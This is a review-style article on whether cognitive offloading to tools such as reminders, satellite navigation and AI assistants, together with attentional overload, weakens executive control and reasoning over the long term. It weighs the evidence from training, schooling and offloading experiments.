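# Long-term effects of cognitive offloading and attentional overload on executive control and reasoning

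## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head to make a mental task easier. People offload when they write a shopping list, set a phone alarm, follow a satellite navigation system, use a search engine or ask an AI assistant to draft a letter. Attentional overload occurs when a person faces more demands on attention than they can process, for example when messages and news alerts keep arriving while they try to read a contract. Since the early 2000s, doctors, psychologists and education researchers have asked whether years of either weaken people's control over their own thinking and their ability to reason. Few people doubt that aids such as reminders are useful in the short term, so the dispute is about whether relying on them for years does lasting harm.

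The standard definition of cognitive offloading, given by Risko and Gilbert (2016) in *Cognitive Offloading*, is the use of physical action to reduce a task's mental demands. This definition is broad enough to include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture, and it neither requires a digital device nor implies harm. In *The impact of digital technology, social media, and artificial intelligence*, Shanmugasundaram and Tamilarasu (2023) describe overload as what happens when the demands of the environment exceed a person's attentional resources. The same inbox can therefore overload one person and not another.

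### The abilities in question

Executive control, also called executive function, is the set of processes that direct thought and action towards a goal. Diamond (2013), in *Executive Functions*, describes it as what people need when habit or instinct would serve them badly, and stresses that it takes effort because carrying on as before is easier than changing course. Its three core abilities are working memory, inhibition and switching. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, tested 137 college students and found that these abilities overlap but are distinct, so a loss in one need not mean a loss in the others.

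Working memory holds information for a few seconds while a person works on it, as when adding up a restaurant bill in one's head. In a common test, an examiner reads out some digits, say 6, 9, 4, 7, and the person repeats them in numerical order. Repeating the digits as heard requires only short-term storage, so Diamond does not count that as a test of working memory, though other researchers do. The exercise trial *Long-Term Flywheel Resistance Training Enhances Cognitive Flexibility in Older Women*, for instance, based its working-memory scores on digits repeated forwards as well as backwards. Two studies that both report on "working memory" can therefore have measured somewhat different things.

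Inhibition means holding back a habitual response or ignoring a distraction, as when someone leaves a buzzing phone alone or decides not to send an angry email. The best-known test is the Stroop task, in which people see colour words printed in a different colour, such as "green" in red ink, and must name the ink colour. Most people slow down and make mistakes because they read the word automatically.

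Switching, or cognitive flexibility, is the ability to change rules or perspective when the situation changes. Diamond's example is a teacher who, when a student fails to grasp a concept, stops blaming the student and tries another explanation. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number. They must work out the current rule from the examiner's feedback and abandon it when the feedback changes.

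Reasoning capacity is the ability to solve new problems and judge arguments, whatever the subject. A person uses it to work out why a washing machine has stopped by ruling out causes one at a time, or to notice that an advertisement's evidence does not support its promise. The usual test is Raven's Matrices, in which the test-taker infers the rule behind a series of patterns and picks the missing piece. Psychologists call the ability it measures fluid intelligence. Raven's is a better test of solving new problems than of judging arguments, which researchers measure with tests of critical thinking.

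Executive control and reasoning are related. Diamond treats reasoning as a higher-order executive function built on the three core ones, and holds that it would be impossible without working memory. If she is right, lasting damage to working memory should also impair reasoning. But poor reasoning need not mean that working memory is damaged, since a person may reason badly about a subject because they know too little about it.

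### Where the claim comes from

The claim that sustained offloading and overload weaken executive control and reasoning over the long run traces to a narrative review, *Understanding Digital Dementia and Cognitive Impact in the Current Era* (Ali, Janarthanan and Mohan, 2024). *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) repeats the claim and cites only that review for it. A narrative review describes what its writers have read without combining the results into a single estimate, and its value depends on what they chose to read.

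The evidence here is hard to trace. Ali and colleagues report that they read 434 articles in full and kept 78 of high quality, but their reference list has 37 entries and their table of findings covers ten works. Most of those ten are reviews, although the selection rules allowed only empirical studies. Three of the ten deal with training or technology meant to improve thinking in older people. Some of the referencing is also loose. For example, they attribute a figure for teenagers' device use to World Health Organization research but cite a web article of expert tips on preventing digital dementia.

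Much of the review's evidence links screen time (hours in front of a television, phone or computer) to test scores, school results or brain scans, but screen time does not measure offloading. A child who watches cartoons for three hours delegates no thinking to the television, while an engineer may need only ten minutes to hand every calculation to a program. Ali and colleagues name reasoning among the abilities at risk but do not tie it to a particular test. They end by calling for longitudinal studies, which a claim about long-term weakening would need.

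They give two origins for the phrase *digital dementia* in their title. Their abstract credits the author of a 2012 German book with coining it, while their introduction traces it to news articles about memory trouble among overworked Koreans. The Korean origin is better supported. In *Zehn Jahre Digitale Demenz* ("Ten Years of Digital Dementia"), the book's author, the psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer (2022), credits Korean scientists with the phrase. Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, has an English example from 2005 about people who rely on their devices so heavily that they cannot recall their own phone numbers. Kong, Yun and colleagues (2012), in *디지털 치매의 문제점 및 해결방안 제안* ("Problems of digital dementia and proposed solutions"), used the phrase at a Korean conference in spring 2012, shortly before the German book came out. They too were describing people who store phone numbers and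 memos and then fail to remember them.

The Korean doctors were reporting clinical impressions. The news agency UPI (2013) quoted Kim Young-bo, of a university hospital in Incheon, who had seen a sharp rise since the early 2000s in young patients with reduced memory spans, most of them heavy users of digital gadgets. But doctors see only the people who come for help, so they miss heavy users whose memory is fine. And in a country where nearly all young people own a phone, most young patients with any complaint will be heavy users.

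Spitzer makes a more ambitious argument. He claims that screen media harm young people's development and education, and that the level of education a person reaches in youth is the most important protection against dementia within human control. He concludes that excessive screen use early in life makes dementia in old age more likely. In an interview with Edith Moroder, *Digitale Medien bewirken ein höheres Demenzrisiko im Alter*, he compares mental decline to walking downhill. Someone who starts from a beach dune soon reaches sea level, while someone who starts from Mount Everest can descend for a long time and still be high up.

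The argument's weak point is that it uses "education" in two senses. In the premise about screens the word covers learning, memory and marks, while in the premise about dementia it means the level of schooling a person attains. A pupil whose marks slip because of a phone may still finish the same school and the same degree, so the argument needs a further reason to think that the lost marks matter sixty years later. The argument also doesn't require anyone to lose an ability they once had. "Digital dementia" has been used to mean forgotten phone numbers, poor concentration in young adults and a raised risk of brain disease in old age, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

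### Too little effort or too much demand

Ali and colleagues conflate two explanations that start from opposite conditions. The first is lost practice, in which a tool does the work, the person makes too little effort, and an ability that needs exercise weakens. They write that many adults no longer practise analytical thinking and rely on technology instead. The second is overload, in which notifications and rapid task switching demand more than the brain can process. They say this strain harms working memory and attention.

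A calendar alert shows how easily cognitive offloading and attentional overload get mixed up. Risko and Gilbert give a phone reminder as a plain case of offloading, while Shanmugasundaram and Tamilarasu list calendar reminders among the stimuli that compete for attention. Both are right, because the alert spares its owner the work of remembering but also interrupts whatever the owner is doing.

Lost practice and overload lead to different predictions. If lost practice causes the harm, it should appear first in the kind of thinking a person has delegated, and people who never practised that thinking much should lose little. Harm from overload should appear in the control of attention, even in someone who delegates nothing. Offloading may also reduce overload even as it reduces practice, because it is meant to lower mental demand. An office worker who writes everything down, for example, may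 be less overloaded as a result. A study that records only hours of device use cannot distinguish these cases.

Ali and colleagues add other causes, including lack of exercise, sleep lost to the blue light of screens, and less time with other people. If these were the actual causes, screens could harm thinking even if the claim about offloading were false. For example, a person who stays up all night watching films loses sleep without offloading any thinking.

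### Three outcomes for one student

Suppose a fourteen-year-old does a term's algebra homework with an AI assistant and gets nearly everything right. This is performance with the tool, meaning what the student and the assistant can do together.

At the end of term, the student takes a test without an assistant and has to solve 3x + 7 = 22. She must subtract 7 from both sides and divide by 3 to get x = 5. Whether she can do this depends on specific skill, meaning knowledge or ability tied to one kind of task.

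General capacity is an ability that serves many unrelated tasks. It helps a student keep several steps in mind in a physics problem, ignore her phone while she reads, and find the flaw in an argument in a history essay. An algebra test does not show whether she can do these things. A researcher would have to give her something she had not practised with the assistant, such as the Stroop task or Raven's Matrices.

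A student's homework marks might rise while her test marks fall and her score on Raven's stays the same. Inferring a weaker general capacity from a poor algebra test requires evidence of transfer, the carrying over of gains or losses from a practised task to other tasks. An adult who has forgotten his French verbs has not thereby become worse at reasoning. So the phrase "unaided performance", meaning how well a person does without the tool, is incomplete unless the task is specified, because an algebra test measures a specific skill while Raven's measures something general.

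The long-term claim is about general capacity, such as the ability to reason. This is the most serious possible harm and the hardest to establish, because any change in that capacity might take years to become visible, whereas a student's failure to learn a term's algebra can show by the end of the term.

### Losing an ability and never gaining it

A student who cannot solve an equation may never have learned how, while her father, who solved such equations easily at school and now cannot, has lost a skill. Both get the same mark on a test, so the mark alone does not show whether a skill was lost or never learned.

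*Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), a commentary from the American research institute Brookings, proposes the term "cognitive stunting" for the risk that AI does the thinking through which a child would have learnt to think. "Cognitive decline" usually refers to loss of function with age, whereas children are still building their abilities. The commentary compares this development with physical growth, which paediatricians assess by checking a child's height against the norm for that age. Children can also miss out on mental practice without computers. Diamond (2025), in *Insights from a Career at the Border of Developmental Psychology*, observes that teachers who believe small children are incapable of self-control often organise the classroom so that the children rarely need it, which deprives them of the practice that would improve it.

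Decline and stunting require different evidence. To show decline, a researcher needs an earlier score and a lower later score from the same person. Stunting can occur while scores rise, so detecting it requires a comparison with similar people. If a student goes from 40 to 50 points over a year while comparable classmates who worked unaided go from 40 to 60, she has improved, but by ten points less than they have. Spitzer's picture of the dune and the mountain is about stunting, even though the word "dementia" suggests decline.

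### How a study can test the claim

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance. They might give half of 200 students an AI assistant for their homework, give the other half none, and then test everyone without it. Chance tends to spread talent, motivation and family background evenly across the groups, so if the final difference is too large to be luck, the assistant probably caused it. These trials are usually short, because few people will let a researcher decide how they use their phone for ten years. Even the flywheel exercise trial, which was long for a randomised trial, ran for 36 weeks.

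A cross-sectional study measures people once and compares them with one another. It might find that students who use AI heavily score lower on reasoning. That could mean that AI use weakens reasoning, that students who find reasoning hard turn to AI, or that a third factor, such as lack of sleep, causes both. A longitudinal study measures the same people repeatedly, so researchers can better tell whether heavy use came before the fall in scores. Heavy and light users may still differ in ways that nobody measured.

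Researchers often report the size of a difference in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation is the usual spread of scores in a group, and the calculation is simple:

effect size = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

If students without the assistant average 60 points on the algebra test, students who had it average 57, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect is −0.3 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who had the assistant would do better than about 38 per cent of those who did not, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Expressing effects in standard deviations makes it possible to compare an algebra mark with a Stroop time in seconds, but it doesn't show how long an effect lasts. A gap of 0.3 SD would support a claim about lasting harm if it were measured five years after the homework, but not if it were measured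 the next morning.

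## How could delegating thinking weaken a general ability?

Suppose the fourteen-year-old who did a term's algebra homework with an AI assistant goes on doing so for three years. Because the assistant solves the equations, she makes less effort and gets less practice, so her algebra weakens or never develops. The loss then spreads to her reasoning in general. The claim that delegation weakens general ability requires every one of these steps, and the harm could stop at any of them. Her algebra could weaken, for example, without affecting the rest of her reasoning.

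Researchers can check each step separately. If the assistant reduces effort, the student should spend less time and thought on her homework than classmates who work without one, though some students will use the time they save to try harder problems. If less effort at home means less practice, her total practice should fall, but it won't if her teacher makes the class solve equations by hand every day. If lost practice weakens the skill, she should fall behind similar classmates in unaided algebra, and fall further behind the longer she delegates, while her history essays stay as good as theirs. If the loss spreads beyond algebra, she should also do worse at tasks she never delegated.

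### Why a capable person stops making the effort

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, treat mental effort as something people spend when it pays. By control they mean, broadly, executive control, and the more of it people exert, the more it costs them. For any task and any level of effort, the value of making the effort is:

expected value of control = (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome, added up) − cost of the effort

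People then choose the task and level of effort with the highest estimated value. Shenhav and colleagues propose that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal brain, makes this estimate. The evidence that mental effort makes a task less attractive comes from experiments in which people avoid tasks that demand control and, within limits, give up rewards to do so.

The formula shows how a tool can lead a student to stop working unaided even though the student's ability hasn't changed. In this example, which uses invented figures, a right answer on the algebra homework is worth 10 points to the student and a wrong answer is worth nothing.

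| Option | Chance of a right answer | Expected points | Cost of effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 20% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Work moderately hard | 60% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Work hard | 90% | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Use the assistant | 85% | 8.5 | 0.5 | 8 |

In a simple example, a right answer is worth 10 points to a student. If she works hard, she is right 90% of the time and the effort subtracts 5 points, so she averages 4. If she delegates to an assistant, she is right 85% of the time but the effort subtracts only 0.5 points, so she averages 8. Working hard is her best option without the assistant, but she delegates when she has it, even though her ability is the same in both cases. A right answer would have to be worth 90 points for the two options to be equal, at an average of 76.

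In the theory, people also weigh later rewards, but at a discount. Solving the equations herself may help the student pass an exam in June. If she counts future points at half their value, the practice has to earn her more than 8 extra points in June to outweigh the gap of 4 today. A student who gives little weight to the June exam will delegate even when she would be better off practising.

On this account, effort should return when the tool goes away or the stakes rise. Some short experiments have found that people give up sooner after a spell of AI help, but they may be just as able as before and only less willing to make an effort. Researchers can test whether willingness or ability has declined by offering a reward for a good unaided score and seeing whether the gap with people who had no AI help closes.

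People differ in how much they dislike mental effort. *Distinct roles of anterior cingulate and subcortical regions* notes that people usually avoid it but sometimes prefer it to idleness. A person who enjoys crosswords doesn't look up the answers, however easy that is. The tool changes little for such a person because they don't delegate the thinking.

### When people misjudge their own ability

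The formula uses the probabilities a person expects, which can be wrong. In the two experiments of *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, people performed best when they expected both a high reward and high efficacy, meaning that trying harder would raise their chance of getting the reward. Someone who thinks effort is useless will try less hard.

Now suppose the student has the same ability but less confidence. She believes that hard work would get her the right answer only 50 per cent of the time, and moderate work 40 per cent. Hard work is now worth 5 − 5 = 0 to her and moderate work 4 − 3 = 1, so even without an assistant she would guess. With one, she delegates every time. Because she never tries, she gets no practice and doesn't find out that she could have solved nine equations in ten. Without practice, her real chance of success falls towards the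 one she imagined, which gives her still more reason to delegate.

Overconfidence can also lead to delegation. A student who takes the assistant's correct answers as a sign that she understands algebra sees no need to practise for June, so she delegates. A surprise test would help her somewhat, because a poor mark would correct her opinion of herself. It would also help the underconfident student, because a good mark would show her that her effort works. The loop should therefore run fastest where people rarely have to work unaided and rarely see how they did.

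This loop fits Risko and Gilbert's framework, which explains offloading partly by people's judgements of their own minds. But the experiments on efficacy show only that expectations change effort during a task. Observing the loop would take a longitudinal study of confidence, delegation and unaided skill.

### What "use it or lose it" means for the brain

The general principle of "use it or lose it" is sound when applied to the brain, where connections between nerve cells strengthen with use and weaken without it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reviews how activity changes the strength of one nerve cell's effect on another. Over longer periods, cells can also grow new physical contacts or lose old ones. In one experiment the paper describes, on cells in a dish, the relative timing of activity in two connected cells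 determined whether their connection became stronger or weaker. That experiment doesn't show what happens to a driver who hasn't planned a route for five years.

Only a longitudinal study with brain scans could show that delegation changes the brain in this way, and Jolakoski and colleagues found very little research of this kind. The repeated scans they cite come from research on ageing, and the studies of people with gaming disorder are mostly cross-sectional. They call irreversible decline caused by AI a modelling hypothesis and an open question. Their own contribution is a set of equations in which AI can lower or raise human reasoning, depending on the values chosen. Some studies that follow adults for years link using a skill to keeping it, but they measure test scores rather than changes in the brain.

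Brain scans taken during a task are poor evidence that an ability has weakened, because activity can be low for more than one reason. Shenhav and colleagues cite studies in which activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate fell as people practised a task. Lower activity in someone using an AI assistant probably reflects less effort at that moment, and does not show that they have lost any ability.

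### Does practising one task improve others?

The most doubtful step is the spread of decline from a specific skill to general ability. Hardly any researchers have tested this directly by taking practice away, but many have tested the reverse by adding practice and looking for gains on other tasks. Psychologists call gains on closely related tasks near transfer and gains on tasks with little in common far transfer. Studying algebra would produce near transfer if it improved a student's geometry and far transfer if it improved their Chinese.

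The largest body of evidence comes from brain-training programs, games that exercise memory, attention or other basic abilities. Companies have sold them with the promise of sharper thinking in daily life. In 2014 more than 70 scientists signed a letter saying that there was no compelling evidence for such claims, and 133 scientists and therapists replied that there was plenty. *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?* (Simons, Boot and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the published studies that leading companies cited, which presumably made the best case for the products. It found extensive evidence that people improve at the trained tasks, less evidence that they improve at closely related tasks, and little evidence that they improve at distantly related tasks or in everyday thinking. None of the studies met all of the review's standards for a good trial.

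Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, reach a firmer conclusion by pooling 14 meta-analyses, which cover 21,968 people and include working-memory training, video games, music and chess. Before any correction, the average far transfer is 0.12 SD. Gobet and Sala then keep only the trials with an active control group, whose members do some other activity and so have similar reasons to expect improvement. They also correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The average then falls to 0.00 SD for every kind of training, though near transfer remains.

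Newer trials mostly fit this pattern. In *Cognitive control training with domain-general response inhibition does not change children’s brains*, 235 children aged 6 to 13 spent eight weeks practising either holding back responses or responding quickly. A year later, the inhibition group still did better on closely related tests, but the groups did not differ in reasoning, school achievement, brain structure or brain activity. In *Evaluating the effects of inhibitory control training as a universal prevention strategy*, children improved at the training game but not at a simpler version of the same task. For older people with mild cognitive impairment, *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* reports far transfer of 0.02 SD at least twelve weeks after training. That estimate comes from five trials with 397 people and has a plausible range of −0.26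 to 0.29.

One good trial suggests the opposite. In *The Impact of Working-Memory Training on Children's Cognitive and Noncognitive Skills*, Berger, Fehr and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 31 first-grade classes in Mainz, Germany, with 572 children in total, to either normal lessons or computerised working-memory training. The training took about half an hour a day for 25 sessions and replaced maths or German lessons. The trained children's working memory improved immediately, but nothing else had improved a few weeks later. After six months, they were ahead in geometry and on Raven's Matrices, and after a year they were also ahead in inhibition. These later gains were 0.24 to 0.38 SD. Three years after the training, the trained children were 16 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school.

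Berger and colleagues think that a better working memory helps a child get more out of every later lesson, so the benefit builds up over time. Most trials stop measuring within a few months and would miss it. Gobet and Sala would answer that with enough trials, a few will look impressive by chance. The Mainz result is hard to dismiss as chance, because the comparison group had real lessons and the gains appeared on several tests. Still, the school-track figure comes from parents' reports and covers only 393 of the 572 children. The inhibition trial also followed children for a year and found no transfer to reasoning. A second trial like the one in Mainz is needed to settle the matter. Until then, the evidence for far transfer from short, narrow practice is weak.

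### What a year of school does

School provides much more mental practice than any training program, and it appears to raise intelligence scores. But able children stay at school longer, so a simple comparison would attribute some of their existing ability to schooling. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, that handle this problem in one of three ways. Some compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are nearly the same age but a school year apart. Others use laws that forced pupils to stay longer. The rest follow people with different amounts of education and adjust for their earlier intelligence.

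The estimates for one extra year are 5.23, 2.06 and 1.20 IQ points respectively, or about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.08 SD on a test with a standard deviation of 15. The smallest is also the least certain. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that it relies on a weak design used mostly to study higher education, and that the true effect of a year at university may be smaller or absent. The estimate for compulsory schooling has stronger support. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different districts, which let researchers compare the military intelligence test scores of over 100,000 young men. Each extra year added about 3.7 points.

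Whether these gains are general is less clear. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school demands more of working memory and reasoning than work or unemployment usually does, which would exercise general abilities. But pupils also learn strategies and test-taking skills, which would raise IQ scores without improving their thinking outside tests. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* examined whether the gains were general, using data on about 1,100 people whose intelligence was tested at ages 11 and 70. More education was associated with better results on particular tests, but the pattern did not fit a rise in one general ability.

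The Covid school closures come closer to an experiment on what happens when schooling is reduced. In *Students’ intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling*, Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2023) tested 424 German secondary pupils in 2020, after months in which pupils on average halved the time they spent on schoolwork. They scored substantially lower than matched pupils from 2002 and 2012. A year later, their scores had changed by about as much as one expects from taking the same test twice, so they had neither caught up nor fallen further behind. The study has no control group, since every pupil in the country lived through the pandemic, and a lot besides schooling changed between the samples. Even taken at face value, the results concern missed schooling, not the use of tools that do pupils' thinking for them.

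### Practice in sustained thinking

School might build the ability to keep thinking hard, which is more specific than intelligence. Brown, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Endurance as Human Capital*, in primary schools in and around Lucknow, India. They define cognitive endurance as how well a person keeps up performance during sustained, demanding mental work. On long tests, most people are more likely to get the same question wrong if it comes near the end.

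The researchers chose schools where pupils had little time for concentrated work and assigned 1,636 children in grades 1 to 5 individually at random to one of three groups. One group solved maths problems on a tablet, which adjusted the difficulty to the child and gave no teaching. Another played demanding puzzle games without letters or numbers, such as mazes and tangrams. The control group had an ordinary study hall, in which a teacher wrote a few problems on the board and pupils mostly did as they liked. Sessions lasted about 20 minutes, one to three times a week, from August to January. The maths and games groups each got 10 to 20 hours of practice.

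Brown and colleagues then gave all the children tests of listening, maths and Raven's Matrices, with the questions in random order and plenty of time to finish. Children in the control group were 12 per cent less likely to get a question right at the end than at the beginning. The practice groups declined 22 per cent less in the second half of the tests, or about 1.3 more right answers per hundred questions, and the figure was almost identical whether they had practised maths or games. The groups did equally well at the start of the tests, so the children who had practised could reason no better when fresh, but they tired more slowly.

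School grades rose too, by 0.099 SD in Hindi, 0.092 SD in English and 0.085 SD in maths. Hindi played no part in either kind of practice, so this looks like a general gain. If so, the gain is modest, and it came from 10 to 20 hours of practice. The study hall is a weak control by Gobet and Sala's standards, because it asked little of the pupils, and children who spend months on a special program may simply feel more motivated. Brown and colleagues reasonably reply that more motivated children should also have done better on the first questions.

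They also tested motivation by promising some classes toys for good scores. The toys raised performance at the start of the test by 16 percentage points, far more than months of practice raised it at any point in the test. As the expected value of control would predict, a child's score depends heavily on whether the effort seems worth it. But the toys did not slow the decline in performance over the test, so endurance seems to depend on more than willingness to try.

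The gain in endurance lasted three to five months after the sessions ended, although it was statistically clear in only one of two calculations. In separate data on 5,300 children in Pakistan, an extra year of school cut the decline by 31 per cent, but it made no detectable difference in the worst quarter of schools. Attending class doesn't seem to be enough, since the gains were concentrated in schools where pupils spent more time working by themselves.

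### From gains to losses

Brain training on one narrow task improves that task and closely related ones, but seldom improves general ability. If losses follow the same pattern, giving up a narrow task, such as remembering phone numbers, should weaken that skill and little else. But the schooling studies and the Lucknow trial involved many kinds of hard thinking, kept up for long stretches, and a child who delegated most of that thinking might not develop the abilities it builds. In that case, the number of tools a person uses would matter less than how much sustained thinking they still do.

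Schofield, one of the economists who ran the Lucknow trial, has suggested that such training could help anyone who gets fewer periods of sustained focus as people turn to short social media posts. The trial only added practice, for children who had little of it. Taking practice away might have a different effect, for several reasons.

Practice probably has diminishing returns. An accountant who reasons all day gains almost nothing from twelve hours of memory games, but she might lose a good deal if she gave up reasoning altogether for ten years. So trials that add a few hours of practice to a life already full of thinking can't show what happens when someone removes thousands of hours of it.

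People may also lose an ability more slowly than they gained it, or not lose it at all. The Lucknow pupils seem to have kept their endurance over the holidays without further sessions. An adult may still use at forty a way of reasoning she learnt at fifteen, even if a child who delegated from the start would never learn it. Results from schoolchildren are therefore better evidence about whether delegating keeps an ability from developing than about whether it weakens one already developed, and they can't be applied to a fifty-year-old manager who has just started using an AI assistant.

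The effect also depends a lot on what replaces the delegated work. An engineer who hands her calculations to a program and spends the hour comparing designs still practices hard thinking, though of a different kind. If she spends the hour scrolling, she loses that practice.

Finally, a real loss of general capacity could be too small to detect. Suppose delegation lowers a specific skill by 0.5 SD, a large drop, and a tenth of that loss carries over to general capacity. The general loss would be 0.05 SD. A simple two-group trial would need more than 6,000 people in each group, several times the size of the Lucknow experiment, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

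## What have reminders, search engines, calculators and satellite navigation done to unaided ability?

If handing over mental work weakens a skill by cutting effort and practice, the effect should already be visible in people who use aids much older than AI assistants. Pupils have used pocket calculators since the 1970s, and drivers have used satellite navigation for more than twenty years. Psychologists have also built small laboratory versions of notes and reminders, which they can take away to test what people can still do unaided.

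### When people choose a reminder

Gilbert (2014), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, ran four online experiments with 1,196 people. Each person dragged ten numbered circles, in order, to the bottom of a box on the screen. Before starting, they read an exception, for example that circle 3 must go to the top. They could keep this in mind, or they could immediately move circle 3 near the top edge so that its position would remind them when its turn came, much as people leave a parcel by the front door. Participants set more reminders when they had three exceptions instead of one, and when arithmetic questions interrupted them. They also did worse from memory alone in those conditions.

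Reminders work very well. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews an experiment in which people forgot about 45 per cent of the items they had to remember when they relied on memory, and about 5 per cent when they used reminders. The experimenters also awarded points to test whether people use reminders sensibly. Suppose someone remembers 55 per cent of items unaided and all of them with reminders. If each remembered item earns 10 points unaided and 5 with a reminder, relying on memory is better, because it earns an average of 5.5 points per item. If each item earns 6 points with a reminder, reminders are better. Young adults tend to choose reminders even when, judging by their own scores, they would earn more by relying on memory.

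One reason people use reminders more than they need to is low confidence. When researchers described the same level of performance in either encouraging or discouraging words, the encouraging words raised people's confidence without changing their accuracy, and the more their confidence rose, the less they used reminders. Another reason is dislike of mental effort. Paying people for good performance reduced the excess use of reminders but did not eliminate it, as one would expect if people weigh rewards against mental effort.

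Gilbert and colleagues also report that people with poorer memory set more reminders, so a survey could find worse memory among people who use them heavily even if reminders do no harm. Results from other tasks are less consistent. In *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025) gave students lists of letters to report back. Students with weaker short-term memory wrote the letters down more often, but only for lists of middling length, since almost everyone can remember two letters and hardly anyone can remember ten.

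### What people remember after copying

In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) tested what people retain once an aid is gone. They had 172 students copy 20 patterns on a tablet. Each pattern was an arrangement of 12 pictures of everyday objects, which the student copied by dragging the same pictures into an empty window. The tablet never showed the pattern and the copy together, so a student could either memorise many pictures in one look or switch back and forth and rely less on memory. For half the students, chosen at random, the pattern took two seconds to open.

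Students who had to wait opened each pattern 2.3 times on average, against 3.6 for the others, and placed 7.2 pictures correctly after their first look, against 5.5. Even without counting the waiting time, they took longer per pattern, 55 seconds against 49. Both groups made very few errors. The students then took an unexpected memory test, rebuilding all 20 patterns. Those who had waited put 7.1 of the 12 pictures in the right place, against 5.9 for those who had opened the patterns freely, a gap of about 0.4 SD.

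The students may have used the two-second wait to rehearse. Grinschgl and colleagues found that the number of looks accounted for most of the difference in memory, which counts against this explanation. But the researchers randomized only who had to wait, not how often each student looked, so this evidence is weaker than the main result.

It also matters whether people want to remember, because they can still learn while using an aid but have less reason to try. In a second experiment, with patterns of eight pictures, the researchers warned half the students about the memory test. The warned students looked back less and remembered more, although those who could open the pattern freely still did worse than those who had to wait. In a third experiment, some students had to offload as much as possible, and those who knew about the test made up almost all of the loss. *Great Expectations* also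 found that people who expected a reminder put less effort into memorising what they had to do, and that thinking about it more deeply at the start cancelled the disadvantage.

### The habit of using reminders

People who have used reminders tend to keep using them. In an experiment by Scarampi and Gilbert, one group had to use reminders and another had to rely on memory. When everyone could then choose, both groups tended to stick with what they had been doing. Similarly, in a study of 158 students by Chiappe and colleagues, those who practised on lists of 6, 8 and 10 letters later wrote down more letters than those who practised on lists of 2, 4 and 6. The difference was largest for short lists, which people need little help to remember.

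Scarampi and Gilbert also found that earlier use of reminders did not change how well people later remembered without them, at least in the short term, so a lasting habit of using reminders does not necessarily mean a loss of ability. In the letter experiment, however, students who could no longer write the letters down rated their own memory lower and felt less motivated to get the letters right. This reaction could feed the loop in which low confidence leads to more delegation.

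### Losing an aid and gaining one

Most of these experiments compare people with and without an aid. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026), in *Get the unbalance right*, studied what happens when people lose or gain one partway through. In their first experiment, 137 students in Trieste looked for the shortest route on paper maps, each with a start, a finish, eight places to visit, ten to ignore and two rules about the order of visits. Some students could draw on the map while planning. Others could use the pen only to write down the finished route, and some of these also had to keep their hands still on the table. After a practice block, every student did one block of maps under the same conditions as in practice and one with the conditions switched. The table gives the average time in seconds per correctly solved map.

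| Group | Practice | Test, same conditions | Test, conditions switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, then no pen | 188 | 162 | 238 |
| Pen, then no pen and hands still | 198 | 164 | 231 |
| No pen, then pen | 232 | 209 | 179 |
| No pen and hands still, then pen | 203 | 204 | 174 |

Students took about 70 seconds longer per map after losing the pen, but only about 30 seconds less after gaining it. Their routes also got worse when they lost the pen, from about 10 per cent longer than the best known route to about 17 per cent longer.

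Florean and colleagues attribute the imbalance to a change of method. Students with a pen mark the places to visit and can then see a rough route at a glance. Students without one have to hold the positions in working memory and plan a stretch at a time. Switching from the easier pen method to the memory method is harder than the reverse. Students with high working-memory scores coped better, and the imbalance disappeared among them.

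The pen users might have become worse planners, or they might only have missed the practice that the others got. The table suggests they missed practice, because students who had never had the pen took 232 and 203 seconds in their first block, not much less than the pen users took when they first worked without it. In the second experiment, with 167 students online, the maps themselves highlighted the places to visit. Students who lost this help took 253 to 267 seconds per map, while beginners who had never had it took 204 to 236. Using the aid seems to have left people somewhat slower than beginners, perhaps because they kept trying a method that no longer worked. However, the two blocks used different maps, so the comparison is rough. Each experiment also took place in a single session of little more than an hour at most, so neither can show whether the disadvantage would have lasted for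 another ten maps or until the next day.

### The Google effect

The phrase "Google effect" goes back to four experiments that Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published in *Science* in 2011. In one, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements recalled more of them than those who believed it would save them, whether or not the experimenters had asked people to remember them. In another, people answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours of words on a screen. After hard questions, they were especially slow to name the colours of words such as "Google". Sparrow and colleagues concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet. The task resembles the Stroop test, but it was designed to detect what people were thinking about, and it is weak evidence of how well they can hold back a response.

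In 2018, Camerer and colleagues published attempts to repeat 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. They repeated one experiment from Sparrow's paper, the colour-naming one, and did not find the effect. Sparrow objected that they had changed the procedure and used computer words that were outdated, since the original experiment dated from 2006. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, therefore followed her comments closely and chose newer words, such as "Whatsapp" and "Spotify". After hard questions, the 89 people he analysed took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to ordinary words. These results were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

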